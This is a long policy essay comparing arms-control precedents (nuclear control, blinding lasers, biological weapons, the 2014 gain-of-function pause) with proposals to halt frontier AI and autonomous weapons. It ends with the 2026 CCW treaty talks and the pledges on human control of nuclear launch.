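Soviet long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets within a few years. In 1964 the Soviet space programme and missile force shared rockets and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both as part of a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

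Integration is how widely a technology is used across the military and the civilian economy. It depends on how many purposes the technology serves and how cheaply people can adopt it. High integration makes inspections riskier for the country that allows them. Inspectors checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones will also learn about the country's other military drones and its manufacturers' trade secrets.

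Countries rarely accept such risks unless they have no choice, as was the case for Germany after the First World War. Allied inspectors had to distinguish machines for making weapons from machines for general use, and many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both weapons and civilian goods. Rheinmetall, for example, produced artillery while claiming to develop railways. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits.

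### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they present as a complete list of those that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Because some of the technologies changed over time, they counted 29 cases. They rated each case on both properties, then looked at what happened when states tried to limit the technology.

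| Military and civilian versions | Use | Cases | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Niche | 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements, with a choice of ways to verify them |
| Hard to tell apart | Niche | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | 16, including warships, aircraft and lasers | Many agreements, verified by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
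| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | 5: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

They call the last group a dead zone. States there need intrusive inspections to catch cheats but cannot afford to allow them.

Space technology began in the easiest group and ended in the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without an inspection system for satellites. In the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove it was harmless. By then armies and businesses also relied on satellites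 for so much that inspections would have revealed a great deal about both. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Worsening relations between the superpowers surely contributed, but the first round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

The theory fits this history well, though the dead zone contains only five cases, and the ratings are partly a matter of judgement. For example, chemical technology and modern biotechnology are both rated as niche in the military and widespread in the economy, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe put them in different groups after examining whether military or commercial interests had mattered more in the negotiations. That makes the theory look somewhat better at predicting results than it is.

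"Dual Use Deception", a 2023 paper on arms control, places AI in a "dead zone", where a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and both are widespread. It predicts that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that an AI system has a military purpose will probably lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States will refuse to give that access because armies and companies will use AI for so many things.

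Their own rules would exclude the subject of this forecast from the dataset. They leave out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, and components such as semiconductors. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widespread, but do not count the lack of treaties on them as evidence, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint. The lack of treaties on AI so far may be equally uninformative.

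The forecast also applies mainly to a narrow moratorium. Distinguishability matters when an agreement forbids a technology's military use but permits its civilian use. A broad moratorium would stop every training run above some limit, so inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden run from other work in the same data centre, and could learn valuable secrets while doing so. Daley therefore places the computing power for frontier AI somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster is relatively easy to find because it is large and draws a lot of power. But the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and inspectors might learn from even a bare log of their use how fast a laboratory works or how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis.

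Better monitoring may not solve this. Daley argues that tools that are better at detecting a forbidden training run are also better at extracting secrets from the data. A country that fears this will share less, which will make its rivals less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement will then use that uncertainty to demand more access.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting observable behaviour instead of what states possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after a violation had done damage. Responding afterwards might be tolerable when a drone strays too close to a warship, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

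### Nuclear energy

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power and development agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues began with the most popular idea, outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check that nobody was building one. After about seven weeks, they unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

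They objected that much of the work needed for power and for bombs was interchangeable, so inspectors would have to check that a country was using a legal plant for power rather than bombs. One type of enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also have to know as much as the plant's operators, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But few scientists that good would want a job policing and auditing. And as long as countries ran their own plants, they would suspect one another, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

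Barnard and colleagues proposed to take dangerous atomic work away from individual countries. A new Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence and light inspection. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, build small research reactors, and run power stations on fuel that had been "denatured", or altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. A country that diverted the fuel from one such power station would need perhaps two or three years to make a few bombs from it, so other countries would have time to react.

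The plan also made cheating easier to see. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation. Inspectors could find an illegal mine much more easily than they could discover that the owner of a legal mine was misusing the ore. This is a strong argument for a broad moratorium on AI, because it is easier to recognise a large training run than to tell whether its purpose is forbidden.

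The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb or a power station without uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", so the authority would have to do its own research to keep up. One of their own forecasts supports this warning, since they thought people might never learn to reproduce on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, and the United States set off a hydrogen bomb six years later. That bomb still needed a fission bomb to ignite it, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

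Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, but leave each country in charge of its own nuclear industry. Each proposal suited the country that made it. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the new system was running, while the Soviet one would have disarmed the only country that had any. The talks ended in deadlock, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

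The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was much narrower. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but could still enrich uranium and make plutonium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the material stayed in peaceful use. Barnard and colleagues had called the chances of safety "hopeless" if countries carried on such work themselves. They were too pessimistic, since most countries that could have built a bomb have not, although North Korea left the treaty and built one, and a few countries that never joined also have them.

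Vaynman and Volpe credit this partly to low integration. Nuclear plants are expensive, few and isolated from other industries, so inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but apparently not that they would learn anything else of military value. The officials even saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

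Frontier AI needs large installations and scarce equipment, two of the features that made nuclear control possible. A draft treaty on superintelligence would monitor AI chips for this reason. A moratorium would also need inspectors who understood the latest research, and they might find policing as unattractive as the physicists of 1946 would have. Barnard and colleagues hoped to recruit good people by having the international authority they proposed do research too, which a body set up only to enforce a halt could not offer.

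Other features do not carry over to AI. Physics sets roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Thieves can copy a trained model without removing the original. Turning a civilian model to military work may take only new instructions, so it could happen in far less than two or three years. An inspector who examines a large data centre may see the work of thousands of businesses.

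### Blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a much narrower ban. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It does not restrict the lasers used in hospitals, factories and telephone networks, or most military lasers.

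*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts the protocol on blinding lasers among the bans that have worked "remarkably well". The rule is simple, and armies gave up little, since they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily. Blinding also seemed especially cruel, though CNAS grants that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.

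CNAS also thinks it helped that the ban defines weapons by their purpose. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but did not think to ban gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. When a weapon is new, nobody knows what form it will take, so a ban based on its purpose is likely to last longer than one based on its design.

The protocol also has large gaps. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate military use, such as aiming a laser at a camera or a gunsight. It has no inspections and no procedure for dealing with violations. In 2018 the US Defense Department accused Chinese personnel of injuring American pilots with lasers near a base in Djibouti. If these were ordinary dazzlers, as Vaynman and Volpe describe them, the protocol probably did not forbid them. It is hard to tell how much the ban has restrained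 anyone, because most armies may not have wanted permanently blinding lasers anyway.

A narrow moratorium on AI could copy the protocol by naming one kind of weapon, which would avoid the need to define AI. CNAS points out that "no AI" is far less clear than "no gas", and compares it to a late nineteenth-century promise to fight wars without industrialisation.

A laser weapon usually looks different from a civilian laser, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot steers, because the difference is in the software. Even if a state let inspectors read the code, it could install another version across its whole fleet after they left, much faster than it could build new missiles. CNAS suggests banning something visible instead, such as all small armed drones, however sophisticated their software is. Armies would have to give up far more under such a ban than under the one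 on blinding lasers.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bases its ban on purpose, and it covers a whole field of science. It forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective use. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. The ban also covers newly discovered germs, because it does not depend on a list.

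The disadvantage is that inspectors would have to establish what the anthrax was for. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The convention has no standing inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections it required. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union had few reasons to cheat. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in a secret programme that other countries had great difficulty detecting.

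Negotiators later tried to add inspections but had failed by 2002. By then equipment that could make either medicines or weapons had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed letting inspectors see their research. Daley adds that the technology was not the only obstacle, since governments also disagreed about export controls and the secrecy of their own defensive work.

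The chemical industry accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, although its products are dual-use too. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this acceptance to the industry's age. Governments already regulated it closely, and by the 1990s it had few secrets left that would help a competitor. Frontier AI companies are much more like biotechnology companies in this respect, because they compete fiercely and much of what an inspector might see would be worth stealing.

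Countries could quickly adopt a ban by purpose for AI, such as forbidding anyone to adapt a model for designing biological weapons, and it would leave most research unrestricted. But the Soviet programme shows the risk of relying on such a ban when cheating is valuable and hard to detect. The laser protocol has no inspectors either, but states have much less reason to cheat on it, and a blinded soldier is at least some evidence of a violation. AI that plans attacks or finds targets may leave no comparable evidence.

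### The pause on funding dangerous virus research

The closest precedent for a pause on AI is the American government's 2014 moratorium on some gain-of-function research with viruses. Gain-of-function research is officially defined as research that "improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". Scientists do it to learn which viruses might start a pandemic, but critics fear that the research itself will cause one. Two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals caused an uproar in 2012. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that year, the government stopped releasing new money for such work (U.S. Government, 2014).

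The pause covered influenza and two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease, SARS and MERS. It applied to any project that scientists could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. Researchers could still study natural strains, unless they expected the tests to have either effect. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) added in answers to common questions that computer modelling and work on isolated genes could continue, as long as nobody made a live virus with the dangerous traits.

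This definition matches the danger quite closely, but applying it requires someone to predict an experiment's result. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, first identified 18 projects that might qualify, then reviewed the details with the scientists. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the NIH director, Francis Collins, said the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions.

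Nearly half of the affected projects were able to resume during the pause. The exemptions may all have been sensible, since making vaccines requires some work on dangerous viruses. But a similar exemption for "national security" in an AI moratorium could let through much of what it was supposed to stop, because a government that feared falling behind could claim that almost any frontier model was urgently needed.

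The government's power to enforce the pause came from its funding. It stopped projects it paid for under contract, but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily and could only encourage privately funded researchers to join them. This approach would work badly for frontier AI, which companies mostly pay for themselves. The pause also did nothing to stop laboratories abroad that did not need American money.

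The U.S. Government said it would end the pause once it adopted a new policy on funding such research. It expected to do this in less than a year but took more than three. Its biosecurity advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of the risks and benefits and finished their recommendations in June 2016. The government adopted the new policy on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. The delay adds to the doubts about the six-month timeline in the 2023 letter on AI.

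Anyone could see when the condition was met, but meeting it did not mean the research had become safe. The new policy replaced the pause with a review of each proposal against eight criteria. One is that no safer experiment could answer the same question equally well. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said a scientist could always meet this criterion by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but he did not think the answer was very useful. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the reviews working before the government ended the moratorium.

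The pause changed how some scientists worked. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the 2012 bird flu studies, told CIDRAP that his group had been looking for important mutations without using live virus, and would now propose testing them in viruses. AI developers would probably adapt to a pause too, by improving their methods on smaller models until they could train large ones again.

Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the policy change was no great shift, because the NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout the moratorium.

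The argument over what counts as dangerous returned in 2025, when an executive order led to another pause. Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under it, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called the removals inappropriate and said a senior official had ordered the staff to submit the whole list for a temporary pause. A moratorium on AI models with dangerous abilities would also need someone to judge what is dangerous, often before the model existed.

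## Autonomous weapons: the attempt to halt one use of AI

Campaigners began trying to stop autonomous weapons long before anyone tried to stop frontier AI. Critics were calling for a complete ban by 2012, and a UN expert called for a moratorium the next year, a decade before the letter about GPT-4. Governments have discussed the idea ever since, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes a ban on blinding lasers, but so far they have not agreed to halt anything.

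### Heyns's call for national moratoria

In April 2013, the law professor Christof Heyns proposed a pause on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for autonomous weapons. He was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), he asked the council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium. Each moratorium would cover at least making, assembling and testing these weapons, buying or transferring them, and deploying or using them. The council received his report but did not itself call for a moratorium.

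The moratorium would have lasted until countries agreed on a framework for these weapons. Heyns did not insist that the framework ban them, so an agreement to allow them under strict rules would also have ended the moratorium.

His list leaves out research and development, although he names both among the activities that arms treaties typically restrict. He thought the value of free scientific inquiry was a powerful reason not to regulate research. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes the proposal as a moratorium on "development", which isn't quite right. Under his proposal, a company could have designed such a weapon and written its software, but not built or tested one.

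Heyns's proposal would not have involved any inspections. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its members to check whether each new weapon is legal, but governments do this internally and need not publish the results. Heyns asked governments only to be more open about how they carry out these checks.

Heyns wanted countries to act early because the risks of a new weapon are hard to judge before it exists, and vested interests make it hard to control afterwards. Governments able to build lethal robots said they had no plans to use them. This did not reassure him, because armies had used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them. He believed no army had yet deployed a fully autonomous lethal robot.

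The US Defense Department had already issued a directive in November 2012 that forbade anyone to develop or field autonomous weapons without going through certain approval procedures. The directive is closer to licensing than to a moratorium, because officials could approve a weapon at any time. Heyns nevertheless praised it as "a form of moratorium".

Countries discussed his report on 30 May 2013, in what Article 36 calls the first international debate on fully autonomous weapons. The new coalition Stop Killer Robots urged every government to adopt the moratorium. Governments instead took the subject to the CCW, where they discussed it without adopting a moratorium.

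### The 2015 letter and the campaign for a treaty

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter about GPT-4, released an open letter on autonomous weapons at a large AI conference. Its signatories wanted a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed by January 2016.

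The signatories feared an arms race that would end with autonomous weapons as common as Kalashnikov rifles. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would need no expensive or rare materials, so any major military power could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, where terrorists and warlords could buy machines suited to assassination or to killing members of a particular ethnic group.

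If anyone can build an autonomous weapon from cheap parts, there is good reason to worry, but a ban is also harder to enforce. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, and autonomous weapons would require no comparable material. The signatories seem to have relied more on researchers' distaste for weapons work. They pointed out that most chemists and biologists do not want to build weapons and had supported the treaties against chemical and biological ones.

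Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed both the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed in 2015 but is not among the prominent signatories of the later letter. A ban on weapons would have had little effect on his laboratory, whereas the 2023 pause would have stopped its most important work. This difference probably explains much of the narrow proposal's appeal to AI researchers.

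### Arguments for a halt

Heyns's report contains most of the arguments that campaigners still use, including one about accountability. If a robot unlawfully kills a family, its commander may not have foreseen the attack, and its programmer may never have heard of the village where it happened. Heyns feared that there could be no adequate way to hold anyone legally responsible.

Another argument concerns dignity. Heyns asked whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if the victims are enemy soldiers and the machine saves lives on average. On this view, a human must make the decision and bear moral responsibility for each death. Anyone who accepts this should want a permanent ban, because improving the software would not remove the objection. Heyns called the question overriding but did not settle it, which may be why he asked for a moratorium.

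Worries about reliability are a better argument for a temporary halt, since new evidence could resolve them. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. Heyns doubted that a robot could recognise surrender, or identify fighters in a war where only their behaviour distinguishes them from civilians. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern AI often fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A model trained to find vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and the army may not discover this until it is fighting there. Human Rights Watch fears that such errors would do the most harm to groups that already face discrimination, and that developers would need mass surveillance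 to collect the training data.

Autonomous weapons might also make wars more likely. Heyns argued that citizens have less reason to object to a war if their government can attack without risking its own soldiers. More people could then die in total, even if each war killed fewer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a robot on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They also expect countries to invest too much in these weapons because nobody knows how good a rival's are.

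### Arguments against a halt

Some researchers think autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. Heyns cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Robots do not panic, take revenge or rape, and they can record what they did. A robot could also move closer to a stranger and fire only if the stranger fired first, where a frightened soldier might shoot someone who turns out to be a civilian. If robots obeyed the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

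That shows only that humane autonomous weapons are possible. An army would still have to choose to build them, and a robot that waits for the enemy to shoot first will often get destroyed. Heyns put a considerable burden of proof on those who want to deploy the weapons, but he accepted that robots might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

The argument from speed is stronger, at least for defence. A missile can reach a ship before the crew can consider each shot, so navies already let machines fire. An enemy can also make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link, which makes a drone that can finish its mission alone much more valuable. But the argument from jamming applies to attack as well as defence, and it would justify the kind of weapon that campaigners most want to stop.

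Others object that rivals will not comply. Josh Lospinoso made a related argument to the Senate in 2023 for continued American investment in these weapons. The objection is strongest against national moratoria like those Heyns proposed, which bind only the countries that declare them. A treaty would help only if its members could trust one another, and autonomous weapons make that difficult because a drone that chooses its own targets can look just like a piloted one.

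Russia argues that existing law is enough, according to the legal news service Jurist. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon the attacker uses. Most governments at the CCW reply that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Heyns made a similar point, noting that the Hague Convention requires fighters "to be commanded by a person". The dispute is partly about whether a general rule needs a specific one to support it. Governments evidently thought so in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers even though the laws of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

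### What counts as selecting a target

Heyns used the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Both the Defense Department and its critics had endorsed this definition. Almost every word of it has since caused problems, especially "select".

When an officer fires a missile at a particular tank, the officer has selected the target and the missile only has to steer towards it. If the officer instead launches a weapon over a region and sets it to attack anything that gives off a certain kind of radar signal, the officer has chosen a type of target, an area and a time, but the weapon finds the individual radar, perhaps much later. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, works roughly in this second way.

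If a person's choice of a type of target counts as selecting a target, then Harpy is not autonomous. Neither is a small drone that hunts for people who match a description, because a person wrote the description, so the definition would exclude the weapon that the 2015 signatories gave as their example. If choosing a type does not count, the definition includes weapons that have existed for decades. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics think the American definition could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

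Heyns tried to distinguish "autonomous" machines from "automatic" ones. An automatic machine, such as a washing machine, works in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one can cope with an open and changing environment. This distinction does not settle how to classify sea mines, which do one simple thing but operate in the open sea.

A definition of autonomous weapons can also be too narrow. One influential definition counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can expand its own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. This would exclude most weapons that armies have or will soon have, so a government could support a ban on those terms without giving up anything.

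A treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets would also ban air defences that save the lives of sailors and soldiers. The American Phalanx system automatically detects, tracks and attacks missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship, and a related system destroys incoming rockets and artillery shells. The 2015 signatories avoided this problem by opposing only "offensive" weapons. Another option is to ban only weapons that attack people. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots has criticised the CCW for delaying prohibitions on these weapons.

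Neither exemption has a clear boundary. An army can put a defensive gun on land that it has just invaded. Phalanx protects ships, but some of the aircraft it can shoot down have pilots. On its border with the North, South Korea has put guard robots that detect people by their body heat. Human operators controlled these robots in 2013, but the robots also had an automatic mode. They are defensive weapons, but in that mode they might attack people.

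### What counts as human control

Diplomats could avoid the word "select" by asking what the humans are doing. In the usual scheme, which Heyns describes, a human is "in the loop" if a person must decide on each attack and "on the loop" if a person watches and can override the machine. A human is "out of the loop" if the machine acts alone, though somebody has still set its goals and switched it on.

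In the middle category, a person supervises the weapon but may not control it. Heyns points out that the machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot see. If the supervisor cannot understand a decision or stop it in time, that person is not controlling it, so Heyns would count the weapon as fully autonomous.

Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee human control of a weapon. People often defer to a computer's recommendation, especially when short of time or unsure whether they have the authority to reject it. An officer who approves a list of targets without checking it meets a requirement for human approval but exercises little judgment.

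Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before attacking, make the scheme even harder to apply. With the same munition, a crew may authorise the attack on one mission and leave the decision to the software on the next. The Lancet, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, reportedly has an autonomous targeting mode. A rule against autonomy would therefore prohibit a setting rather than a weapon, and an inspector examining a Lancet in a warehouse could not tell whether its crew would use that setting.

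Campaigners want "meaningful human control", while the US Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". The American standard is weaker because it can allow a weapon to attack without anyone approving the individual strike, provided that the military has designed the weapon well, tested it and trained its operators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find both phrases too vague to enforce, since nobody has specified how to measure meaningful control in a fast battle or how much judgment is sufficient.

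### Defining weapons by their behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include AI researchers and a specialist from the US Army War College, want regulators to look at how a system behaves instead of what its makers call it. They would give a military system extra scrutiny if it met both of these criteria:

1. It cannot work without modern AI methods, such as neural networks, and these create risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
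2. At least one ability that depends on AI helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

These criteria sort weapons differently from the standard definition, and the table applies both to six systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves discuss Harpy, Lancet and Lavender, the Israeli software that flags people for possible attack.

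| System | Selects and attacks without further human action? | Meets the two criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remotely piloted drone | No | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | Arguably | No |
| Harpy | Yes, if choosing a type of target is not enough | No, because its tracking is simple and predictable |
| Phalanx | Yes | Probably not, if its software follows fixed rules |
| Lancet | Yes, in its reported autonomous mode | Yes |
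| Lavender | No, if a human approves each strike | Yes |

The approach has the advantage of leaving out most of the old weapons that have complicated the debate while still including Lavender. But despite its name, the first criterion depends partly on how the software works. A weapon with old-fashioned software that mistakes a bus for a lorry behaves just as badly as one with a neural network that makes the same mistake, yet only the second would get extra scrutiny. To apply the criterion, an inspector would also need to know what was inside the software, which is what armies least want to show.

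The criteria would make a poor boundary for a moratorium. Because they include software that only gives advice, a halt based on them would stop much of the intelligence work of a modern army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues intend them to trigger oversight, and most of their five proposals are for regulation:

- Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly restrict AI that gives advice on nuclear strategy.
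- Create international standards for testing AI weapons, through a voluntary group of countries that keeps updating them.
- Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- Clarify when an enemy may lawfully attack civilian AI models, data centres and researchers because an army uses their work.
- Have universities and companies publish rules that keep civilian AI research separate from military work.

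The testing proposal would be easier for armies to accept than a treaty with inspections, because each government would test its own weapons without revealing how they work. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure a rival. Simmons-Edler and colleagues justify the ban on AI generals by saying that command should stay under "meaningful human control", even though they have just criticised that phrase for having no measurable meaning. Their last proposal depends on institutions restricting themselves, as some AI companies do through their own rules on military use.

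### The treaty talks of 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. In early September 2026, an expert group met to finish a report that could serve as a basis for a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats were unsure the group would agree on anything. The group did agree on a text, which *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes as a definition of such weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

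The next month, countries voted on the issue in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The vote on 29 October was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that has criticised the opponents of a treaty, but the count is not in dispute.

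The 163 countries called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", but an instrument can be voluntary, and not all of them endorsed a binding ban. A count that Stop Killer Robots made during the CCW's review conference in November is a better guide to support for binding rules. The campaign's headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. The 98 are a large group, but they do not include the two countries whose opposition mattered most.

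That conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, was supposed to decide whether treaty negotiations would start. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, sent a video message asking for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as reported by Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed that countries negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces what then happened to the wording:

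| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | To negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
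| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia made the last objections. It reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions, and its chief delegate is said to have claimed that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold describes fewer American objections on the final night, but the United States favoured voluntary norms throughout and had voted against the October resolution. It may have had little need to object because Russia was refusing even weak wording.

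The expert group will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide only after that, again by consensus, whether it should be binding. The summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which makes the result sound firmer than it is. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate for binding rules.

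Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Countries did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and both would almost certainly stay out of this one. A treaty without them might still make autonomous weapons disreputable, but it would not directly restrain the countries its supporters worry about most.

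The other option, which Cleobury proposes in the RSIS commentary, is for each country to declare its own moratorium. Countries could avoid the argument over definitions by choosing their own wording, although Cleobury concedes that differently worded promises would carry less weight and cause disputes of their own. The proposal also covers only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Countries already may not lawfully use those weapons, so the promise would add little beyond a commitment not to develop them.

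Heyns had wanted countries to stop while they negotiated, but they carried on, and the technology advanced faster than the negotiations. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed 26 military systems from nine countries that they thought met their criteria or soon would, 14 of which armies had already deployed. The list is generous, as it includes planning software and some vehicles whose ability to choose targets is uncertain. Still, a moratorium on deployment would now mean withdrawing weapons in the middle of a war, which is much more to ask of countries than a moratorium would have been in 2013.

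### Human control of nuclear launch

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on a much narrower limit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cleobury considers this a form of moratorium, since each country in effect declared that it would not hand that decision to a machine. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

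The statement was easier to agree on than a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because neither president had to scrap a weapon or give up an advantage that he was known to want. Armies want drones that can find targets despite jamming, but few leaders want a computer that can start a nuclear war without them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention an argument that giving AI a larger part in nuclear command could strengthen deterrence, and they call that view extremely dangerous.

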